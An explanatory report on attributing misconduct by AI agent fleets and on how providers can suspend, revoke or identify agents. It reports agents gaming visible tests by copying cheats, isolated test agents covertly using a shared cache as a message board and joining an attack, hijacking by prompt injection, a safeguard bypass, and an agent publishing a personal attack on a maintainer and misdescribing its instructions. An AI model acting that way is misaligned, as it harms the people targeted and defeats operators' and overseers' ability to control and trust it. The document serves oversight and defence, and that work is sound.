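Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the code of six neighbors. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. On the first problem, 11 percent of the other agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30 percent cheated three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, only 12 percent were cheating after three rounds.

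An investigator who saw only the results would find dozens of agents breaking the same rule for the same operator and might well conclude that the operator had ordered it. Comparing the agents' work might not reveal how the cheating had spread, because every agent that cheated in the first experiment wrote original code. Someone who tested the fleet later might also find nothing wrong, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the networks' second problem.

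Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task involved programming, so the results don't show how often this happens in real fleets. But some teams cheated without a planted example. In teams of four and 16, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, while the shared record was still empty.

The cause was a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. An operator who writes such a sentence makes cheating much more likely without ordering it. This is careless, and the provider could probably deal with it by asking the operator to change the instructions.

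Coordination between agents doesn't prove that someone planned it either. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a store for notes. The prompts described the store as the agent's own workspace and never mentioned other agents, but all four shared it.

Two of the four agents each had half of the same problem. In one run, one agent had to add the digits of 659838, which makes 39, and another had to add the digits of 861298, which makes 34. Each had to report the product of the two sums without knowing the other's number. Each saved its own sum, looked at the store again, found the other agent's sum and submitted the correct answer, 1,326.

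With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, agents read one another's entries in all 50 runs. When the researchers removed an ordinary instruction to check the workspace again before submitting, agents read one another's entries in only one run of 50. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment independently and got the same two results. An operator could easily include such an instruction to encourage careful work, without knowing that the agents shared a store.

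Abrahamsson and colleagues also describe an incident from July 2026. Agents in OpenAI test environments that were supposed to be isolated from each other detected one another's traces in a shared software cache and began using it as a message board. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board within a week. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

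If 700 social media accounts had attacked one target together, investigators would have looked for whoever organized them, but these agents had organized themselves. Investigators could reasonably hold OpenAI responsible for failing to keep the agents apart, but not for ordering the attack.

### Hijacked agents and stolen keys

Sometimes the person who intended the harm is not the operator. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent may follow them. Meta has built a classifier to detect these attacks, and Anthropic lists prompt injection of OpenClaw agents among the methods that opportunistic criminals use. A hijacked agent still has its usual key, accounts and internet address, so the records that normally identify an operator lead to the operator whose agent was hijacked, not to the attacker.

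A stolen key has the same effect on billing records. Criminals stole one company's AI key from one of its software suppliers and used it to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. The company might therefore have seen no sign of a break-in on its own systems.

These causes leave different evidence, though an investigator may need records from several companies to find it.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
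|---|---|---|
| The operator ordered the misconduct | An order in the operator's messages or the agent's settings | Written instructions that forbade it, dated before the misconduct |
| The model misbehaved unprompted | The same model does the same thing for other customers with ordinary instructions | Repeated tests with the same instructions and inputs never reproduce it |
| Someone hijacked the agent | The agent read a hidden command shortly before it changed its behavior | The agent had read nothing from outside |
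| Someone stole the key | Requests from unfamiliar software or addresses, alongside the owner's normal work | The requests fit the owner's usual tasks and equipment |

An incident may have more than one cause. For example, an attacker's hidden command may succeed both because the model follows instructions too readily and because the operator gave the agent access it did not need.

### When the provider's model may be at fault

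A provider investigating an agent fleet has to judge the output of its own model, whereas Meta staff investigating a troll network judge what other people wrote. The provider may have to choose between blaming a customer and admitting a defect.

In Vaid's experiments, how often agents cheated depended heavily on the model. With one accepted cheat in the record, 96 percent of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated, compared with 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. In a related experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Two operators who gave their agents the same instructions could therefore find that one fleet cheated and the other didn't because they used different models.

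Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, so this result doesn't show that every Claude model is more reliable than every OpenAI model. Vaid also cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

A provider has an incentive to blame the customer, because a ban affects one account, while admitting a defect could oblige the provider to correct the model for everyone and might expose it to legal claims. The provider also has a reason to find defects, because businesses will not keep paying for agents that break their rules. Outsiders can't tell which incentive was stronger in a particular case unless the provider lets them examine the evidence.

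Published threat reports don't help much, because they are mostly about deliberate misuse. Meta says the AI security section of its August 2026 report leaves out incidents caused by AI systems and unintended behavior, except for a recent case in which an unreleased model, Muse Spark 1.1, interacted with a real website during a security test. A search for a hostile operator would have missed the cause, which was an incorrectly configured test environment belonging to another company.

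Investigators can separate some of these causes by repeating the task. They could give the fleet's instructions to several models and give the original model more ordinary instructions. If the misconduct occurs only when the original model has the original instructions, both the provider and the operator contributed to it. An independent investigator could run the same tests if the provider still offers that version of the model.

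### The agent that attacked a maintainer

An operator can also use several providers, so that none of them sees all the work. Meta notes that hostile groups typically use a variety of models and platforms. In February 2026, an agent whose operator used several providers published a personal attack, and nobody knew who was running it.

The agent used a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun to propose a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026), writing as the case unfolded, noted that the account's profile contained crab and lobster emoji associated with the agent software OpenClaw. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer matplotlib maintainer, rejected the code. The project requires human involvement in new contributions, and Shambaugh had prepared this task for beginners. The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name.

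The emoji helped identify the software, but anyone can run OpenClaw. Nobody claimed the agent in the days after the attack. Shambaugh considered two explanations in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Someone might have told the agent to write the post or to retaliate against critics. Or the agent might have written it because of its "soul" document, a file that describes its personality and that both the operator and the agent can edit.

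According to a later post on Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog, GitHub's public activity data also showed that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours into that period. This is good evidence that a program was running the account, but weaker evidence that the program attacked him without being told to, because an operator can send an agent a message at any time.

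A further post on The Shamblog describes how someone eventually came forward anonymously as the operator. The operator called the agent a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software, and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The operator had supervised the agent mostly through short messages, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and had switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent was doing.

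If that is true, each provider could have cut off access to its own model, but the operator could have continued with another company's. No provider could have reconstructed the agent's whole history from its own records.

The operator also published the soul document, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God". It contained the instruction "Don't stand down", but also an instruction not to be an asshole. The operator did not know when the "Don't stand down" line was added to the file, which the agent could edit. The agent may therefore have written one of the instructions most likely to have led to the attack.

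Shambaugh put the odds at 75 percent that the agent acted without direction, 20 percent that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5 percent that a person was pretending to be an AI. One clue was that the operator's post contained curly apostrophes while the agent's posts contained straight ones, which suggests that the operator wrote the text elsewhere and pasted it in. This helps distinguish the operator's writing from the agent's, but it doesn't rule out that the operator asked for the attack.

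The odds are one well-informed victim's judgment. Shambaugh acknowledges that the operator could not be verified and had a reason to play down their involvement. The soul document could have been made up, and no outsider had logs of the agent's activity beyond GitHub.

Knowing what led to the post matters for preventing the next attack. If the operator ordered it, stopping that person may be enough. If a fairly ordinary personality file led to it, other people's agents could do the same without anyone wanting them to. Shambaugh thinks the exact explanation matters little, because personal attacks have become easy to produce and hard to trace either way. That is true of the harm, but not of prevention.

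### When logs make agents easier to attribute

An agent's misconduct may still be easier to attribute than a person's. Investigators seldom have a record of what a troll farm's manager told the staff, but an agent's log can contain every instruction it received, every document it read and every action it took. Investigators can also rerun a model with one instruction changed, which they can't do with a human suspect.

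Investigators can use a detailed log to clear an agent as well as to incriminate it. In the arithmetic run described by Abrahamsson and colleagues, the two agents that did not need each other's help happened to save their results under the same name, "eighth_term". One saved 52, and the other overwrote it with 77. When the first agent read the entry, it recognized that 77 was wrong for its own task and submitted 52. The step-by-step log shows that the two agents had only chosen the same name, whereas a simple count would record this as one agent using another's data.

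Such logs are most useful when one company has the complete record, including the operator's instructions, changes to the agent's memory and the outside material it read. The July 2026 incident was closer to this. It took place in OpenAI's own test environments, and METR could describe it in some detail. The company also has to know who was using the key, because a log can show that an order to attack someone came through a customer's account without showing whether the customer or a thief sent it.

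The advantage largely disappears if the operator splits the work between providers, runs the model on a private computer, or has an agreement that the provider will not keep prompts. In the matplotlib case, the most complete record was probably on the operator's machine, and the operator could choose which parts to publish. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, because its activity there was the best record outsiders had.

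Investigators also have to be careful with what agents write about their own motives. Many of the agents that cheated in Vaid's experiments wrote that the team had accepted a similar solution. But Vaid gave more weight to the experiments that changed only the label on the cheat, because a model's written reasoning can leave out the real causes of its behavior. The matplotlib agent's account was even less reliable. After the attack, it wrote that its operator had told it to stop wasting time on arguments with maintainers, but in the same comment it claimed to have deployed itself and given itself that advice.

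## How can a provider stop a fleet without cutting off innocent customers?

An investigator may need days to find out whether an operator ordered the misconduct, the model misbehaved or a thief was using the key. A fleet can do a lot of harm in that time, so the provider often has to act before it knows. The provider can limit the damage of a mistake by cutting off as little as possible and making the cut-off reversible.

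### Six scopes, from a session to a model

| Scope | Evidence the provider needs | What stops | Whom a mistake may hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | Signs that one conversation or task is going wrong | That task | The person waiting for it |
| Agent | Records that tie the misconduct to one agent's identity | Everything that agent does | Everyone who relies on that agent |
| Key | Signs that someone has stolen or misused the key | Every program that uses the key | The customer's other programs and users |
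| End user | Harmful requests that carry one user's identifier | That user's requests through that customer | The user |
| Organization | Evidence that the customer is responsible or doesn't control its users | All the customer's keys, agents and users | Employees and clients who did nothing wrong |
| Model | A danger in the model itself, or a legal order | Every customer's use of that model | Everyone who uses it |

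The order can vary. In the example of the software company that served 2,000 hotels through one key, blocking one hotel would affect far fewer customers than revoking the key.

OpenAI stops single sessions when it suspects that an agent has misread its instructions, for example while deleting data. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a flag means only that someone should review the agent's actions, not that the customer broke a rule or the agent disobeyed. This standard of evidence is low, but a mistaken stop usually disrupts only one task.

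Even this narrow cut-off can be hard to reverse. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that some users can read the findings and let a paused chat continue, but API customers can't resume a stopped conversation. Stopping one session also does little against a hostile fleet, because the operator can start another.

A customer whose key has leaked is usually the victim, so the provider can revoke the key without finding that the customer did anything wrong. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises customers to revoke a compromised key promptly and replace it. Revocation interrupts the legitimate work of every agent that uses the key until it gets a new one. For a customer with 40 agents, that means all 40 if they share the key, but only one if each has its own.

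A provider needs stronger evidence to cut off a whole organization, because doing so also stops people who had no part in the misconduct. Anthropic, for example, suspended more than 60 Belo employees at once. OpenAI describes a gradual process for GPT-5. If a customer's requests repeatedly reach a high level of risk, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. It ends the customer's access to the model only if the requests continue, usually for more than seven days. This usually gives an honest business at least a week to find the user responsible.

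### Two models withdrawn from everyone

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all its customers without finding that any customer had done anything wrong. On 12 June, three days after the models' release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals. The order was an export control, a restriction on what companies may supply to foreigners, and it also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

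Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models remained available.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that one narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic later reported, based on its own tests, that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, though it had a commercial interest in the result.

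Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. The classifier also flags more harmless programming requests than before, so innocent customers still face a little disruption.

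In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The firm advised companies to look for every internal tool and autonomous agent that might call the two models. Companies could switch those agents to another model, but they first had to check that their contracts and data rules allowed it.

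A provider can spare innocent customers only if it can tell them apart from those it must cut off. The order targeted foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not separate them from its other customers. A list of approved organizations is much easier to enforce. On 26 June, before lifting the general controls, the government allowed a set of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again.

### Labels for end users

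Businesses can help the provider make narrower cut-offs by attaching the same string to every request from a given end user. OpenAI calls this string a safety identifier. It is often a hash of the user's email address, which is a scrambled version that is always the same for the same address and can't be directly unscrambled.

According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers its most capable cybersecurity models, OpenAI may temporarily cut off a whole organization over suspicious activity if the business doesn't use user identifiers. With identifiers, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Customers who think OpenAI has made a mistake can ask support to restore access before the seven-day restriction ends.

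OpenAI also uses identifiers to act against suspicious biological and chemical activity. It may first delay a user's responses while it runs more checks, and it blocks the identifier when it has high confidence in a violation. OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an individual identifier. A business could give a wrongly blocked user a new one, but someone evading a block would want one too, and OpenAI tells businesses to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. OpenAI therefore needs a way to unblock identifiers it blocked by mistake.

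Anthropic also accepts user identifiers but doesn't require them. Its *API Safeguards Tools* advises businesses to warn, slow down or suspend users who repeatedly break the rules, which an honest business can do without involving Anthropic. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes an intermediary that forwards a business's requests to several AI companies and attaches the user's identifier in the form each company accepts.

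These labels are only as reliable as the business that assigns them, and a dishonest business could put an innocent customer's label on a harmful request. The provider should therefore check whether the requests under each label look like one user's work, for example whether they concern the same projects.

Hashing also protects privacy less than it seems to. Anyone with a list of email addresses can hash them all and look for a match. A business can avoid this by giving each user a random number and not sharing the list that links numbers to names.

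### Why a revoked agent may keep working

An agent may keep running for some time after someone revokes its permission. Many services let agents in with a token, a signed digital pass that identifies the agent and has an expiry time. The service can check the signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer, which is fast, but this check misses any revocation made after the token was issued.

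According to GDP Labs' *Agent Lifecycle*, a guide to software for managing agents, suspended and revoked agents cannot receive new permissions but can keep using their existing tokens until the tokens expire.

Suppose 1,000 agents each send one fraudulent message a minute, using one-hour tokens issued at different times. When the provider revokes the agents, their tokens have an average of 30 minutes left, so the agents can send another 30,000 messages. With five-minute tokens, they could send about 2,500. The shorter tokens would require 12,000 renewals an hour instead of 1,000.

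Services can instead check with the issuer before they accept a token. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) explains that this online check makes revocation possible but delays each transaction, while a token that services check entirely offline is extremely hard to revoke.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) tested a compromise in which a program that approves agents' actions checked for revocations every five seconds. The program began rejecting all of a revoked agent's requests within 2.6 seconds on average and 5.2 seconds at most. When it lost contact with the revocation service, it refused requests as soon as its stored information expired. This is a sensible precaution against a harmful agent, but a network failure would also stop innocent agents.

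Another problem is that revoking one agent may not stop the agents it has delegated work to. In an example from the paper on capability tokens, an agent called Atlas organizes a trip and gives a flight agent, Skyway, permission to book seats. If Skyway's token contains a reference to Atlas's, an airline can check the whole chain and refuse Skyway once someone has revoked Atlas. Without that reference, Skyway could keep booking.

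*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that contracts include a legal "kill switch", under which revoking a permission also invalidates every permission derived from it, including those of sub-agents. The technology for this is incomplete. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards, found no production-ready standard that let every service trace a chain of several agents back to the person who started it.

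*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, concludes that existing sign-in standards work well for agents inside one organization but may fall short when agents work across several. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes an extension that prevents an agent from passing on more permission than it has. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) lists other drafts, including one from February 2026 on global token revocation and one from June on certificates for agents. Until services adopt a common standard, a provider can't assume that other companies will honor its revocations.

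### Switches that operators already have

Several software companies sell controls for stopping agents. The businesses that run the agents usually operate these controls, so a model provider that suspects one agent can ask its customer to stop it.

| Control | What an administrator can stop | Protection against mistakes | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Entra | One agent, the blueprint behind many agents, or every agent identity in the organization | A test mode shows what a broad block would affect | Running agents may fail |
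| MuleSoft | One agent's access to the models behind a gateway | A person reviews each case first and can undo the quarantine | Covers only connections where the business has installed the control |
| Okta | One agent, by disabling three separate components | An administrator decides every case | Existing tokens work until they expire unless someone revokes them too |

Disabling a single agent in Microsoft Entra preserves its identity and records. Disabling the blueprint stops every agent made from it, which makes sense if they all have the same fault, but not if one agent among a hundred has read a malicious email. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* warns that blocking agent identities may lead employees to run agents under ordinary software identities, where they would be harder to recognize.

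MuleSoft's system flags behavior such as leaks of personal data, but it doesn't quarantine an agent until a person has looked at the evidence. According to MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, administrators must enter the same setting for identifying agents in both the detector and the quarantine switch, or the switch may not block the agent that the detector flagged.

Okta doesn't have automatic triggers yet but plans to add them. It advises customers who need a quick response to set up alerts and prepare written instructions for their staff. A harmful agent could keep running all night if nobody is watching the alerts.

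Good records help a provider both justify a cut-off and reverse it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends classing agents as registered, active, suspended or retired, so that revoking an agent's permission doesn't delete its history.

### Identifiers for agents and the objections to them

Most of these controls work only inside one company's systems. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier that other companies could recognize. In the paper's example, an agent that collects recommendations from many websites malfunctions and starts spamming them. A site can already cancel the agent's access to its own service, but this doesn't stop the agent from moving to another site. With an identifier, the sites can block the instance and report it to the company that runs the agent, which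 can then shut down that one instance.

The identifiers could also link an agent to the agents it creates. If a scammer's agent started sub-agents at several AI companies to make phone calls, investigators could follow the links back to the original agent. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the scammer could avoid this by using a company that doesn't use identifiers or by running the agents privately.

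*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked tokens. The first identifies the user, the second identifies the agent, and the third, signed by the user, states what the agent may do for them. The third token should have an expiry time or an address where services can check whether it has been revoked. Revoking it would stop the agent without locking the user out of their own accounts. If the agent instead logs in with the user's credentials, a service may have to block both the agent and the user.

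Neither proposal establishes who caused the misconduct, since a hijacked agent still has a genuine identifier and valid tokens.

An attacker might also invent an identifier or attach someone else's to their own agent. Digital signatures help against invented identifiers, but Chan and colleagues warn that an innocent user might lack the expertise to show that the system had failed. They recommend against using an identifier as the only evidence.

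Privacy is another objection. An agent that uses one identifier for months leaves a detailed record of its user's interests, and a government could force a company to reveal who the user is. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, add that less anonymity could deter whistleblowers. They suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the user's name and disclose it only when necessary. Websites would then learn less about the user, but the intermediary's records would attract thieves.

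Identifiers would also be a burden, especially for people who run their own agents and might lose access to services that require them. The 2024 paper therefore recommends limited experiments, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people, and keeping services open to agents without identifiers. This seems right while the technology is unproven, although it means identifiers can't stop a determined operator.

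### How sure does a provider need to be?

The evidence a provider needs depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that a fleet is guilty, C the cost of wrongly acting against an innocent fleet, and H the harm of wrongly waiting when the fleet is guilty. The average cost of acting is (1 − p) × C, and the average cost of waiting is p × H. Acting is better when:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

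This is the same as:

p > C ÷ (C + H)

Suppose a fleet would do 50 units of harm if the provider waited. If permanently cutting off an innocent operator would also do 50 units of harm, the cut-off is justified when the probability that the operator is responsible for the fleet is above 50 ÷ (50 + 50), or 50 percent. If a reversible pause would do an innocent operator only 5 units of harm, it is justified when that probability is above 5 ÷ (5 + 50), or about 9 percent.

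With a 9 percent threshold, about ten out of 11 fleets paused right at the threshold would be innocent. That is acceptable only if a pause does little harm to innocent customers. If the provider takes three weeks to answer an appeal, it has to count those weeks in C.

A pause and a ban also depend on different probabilities. For a pause, p should be the probability that the agents are doing harm, whoever is to blame, while for a ban on the operator it should be the probability that the operator is responsible. When an attacker has hijacked a fleet, the probability of harm may be 95 percent and the probability that the operator is responsible 5 percent.

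The formula also leaves out bystanders, who lose service even when the provider is right about the fleet. If their total loss is B, the threshold becomes:

p > (C + B) ÷ (C + H)

When B is larger than H, the threshold is above 100 percent, so even certainty about the fleet wouldn't justify the cut-off. Google's stated policy is to disable only the AI service that a customer misused, which keeps B low.

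Nobody can measure these harms precisely, and a provider may estimate them in its own favor. Customers bear most of C, so the provider may underestimate it. The provider may also hesitate to cut off a large customer whose fees it doesn't want to lose. Writing down the estimates before a cut-off would at least let a reviewer challenge them.

### A reseller with 1,000 users

Suppose an honest reseller called Marlow Desk serves 1,000 users. One user's 40 agents are emailing companies and asking them to pay invoices into a new bank account. The provider thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the user is committing fraud and an 80 percent chance that the change of bank is genuine. The harms are the same as above: 50 units from waiting, 5 from a wrongful pause and 50 from a wrongful permanent cut-off.

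The provider first has to decide how much to suspend. If it suspends Marlow Desk for a day and each of the other 999 users loses 0.2 units, bystanders lose about 200 units. That is four times the harm at stake, so the provider shouldn't do it even if it is certain of the fraud. But Marlow Desk labels its users' requests, so the provider can stop only the 40 agents. A 20 percent chance of fraud justifies pausing them but not cutting them off permanently.

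The provider pauses the agents, keeps their logs and immediately notifies Marlow Desk, which notifies the user. The notice should identify the agents, the suspected fraud, the kind of evidence and the deadline for the review. OpenAI can already send businesses machine-readable warnings and deactivation notices. However, *Safety*, OpenAI's technical reference for these notices, allows the reason to be left blank, which would leave an honest user with no specific accusation to answer.

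Someone who didn't make the first decision then reviews the case and looks for new evidence. OpenAI lets users request a review of a warning, suspension or closure, but in this example the review starts automatically, because the user may not know how to ask. The reviewer gets the payment records from Marlow Desk, asks the user about the new bank account and reads everything the agents read before sending the emails.

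Suppose the reviewer finds that the user told the agents to impersonate other companies' suppliers, and that this evidence is 36 times as likely if the user is guilty as if the user is innocent. The odds of guilt rise from 1:4 to 9:1, a probability of 90 percent. The provider revokes the user's access and warns the companies that received the emails, without disrupting service for Marlow Desk's other users.

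Suppose instead that the user had forbidden any change to bank details, and that the agents had read an email with a hidden command. If this evidence is five times as likely with an innocent user as with a guilty one, the odds of guilt fall to 1 to 20, a probability of about 5 percent. The provider shouldn't ban the user, but it should keep the agents paused until the user has protected them against the same trick. It should then restore the agents with their settings and memory, and remove the suspicion from the user's record.

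The review may also be inconclusive. Suppose the probability of guilt is 30 percent after a week, and the user is about to lose a contract because the agents are still paused. If continuing the pause would now do 50 units of harm to an innocent user, and guilty agents could still do 50 units if restored, the provider would need a 50 percent probability of guilt to justify continuing. It could instead restore the agents on the condition that a person approves each email before it goes out. If this reduces the harm the agents could do to 2 units, the provider would need a probability above 71 percent to keep them paused, even if the pause did only 5 units of harm to an innocent user.

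### Urgent harm and unfinished work

A provider can act on weaker evidence when the harm is urgent. If a fleet might cause 5,000 units of harm, even a cut-off that does 50 units of harm is justified when the probability that the fleet is guilty is above 1 percent. Waiting for a person to approve a pause could then be a mistake. If a guilty fleet does 50 units of harm an hour and the reviewer needs three hours, the delay allows 150 units of harm. The provider should let software pause the fleet and have a person check the decision immediately afterward.

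An urgent threat can also justify pausing more customers. If Marlow Desk did not label its users, and one fleet threatened 1,000 units of harm, the provider could pause the whole reseller once the probability exceeded about 20 percent. It should restore the other 999 users as soon as Marlow Desk identifies the one responsible.

Stopping an agent can itself do damage. An agent stopped partway through a task might have deleted an old file but not saved the new one, or paid for a flight but not the hotel. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt's point that stopping an agent in a high-stakes setting may cause significant economic loss.

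OpenAI tells customers that stopping a request doesn't undo what the agent has already done, and that a registered block doesn't prove that the agent has stopped. It advises them to keep the records, check the agent's work and not restart the blocked task automatically.

When the risk is low, the provider can refuse new tasks and let the agents finish their current ones. It can do this by not renewing their access tokens, which work until they expire. This gives an innocent fleet time to finish, but it also lets a harmful one keep running, so in an emergency the provider should revoke the existing tokens as well.

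Operators can prepare by regularly saving their agents' work. Chan, Wei and colleagues also recommend rollbacks, which restore an earlier state or cancel a transaction. Rollbacks can't reverse physical injuries, and they may lead operators to supervise their agents less carefully if someone else will pay to undo the mistakes.

### Operators who come back

A banned operator can open another account with Marlow Desk, go to a different reseller or use another company's model. A new account usually has a new identifier, so blocking the old one does little by itself. OpenAI suggests that businesses require a login, and says that asking for a credit card or identity document reduces the risk further. In the example, Marlow Desk would have to check 1,000 people to make it harder for one to return. That may be reasonable for agents that send payments but excessive for agents that summarize articles.

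The provider can also check whether a payment card, server or something else links the new account to the banned one. Such links are stronger evidence than similar prompts or behavior. Even a certain match shows only that the same person has returned, and the original ban may have been a mistake. The provider should therefore pause the new account while it checks the original finding, and restore both accounts if that finding was wrong.
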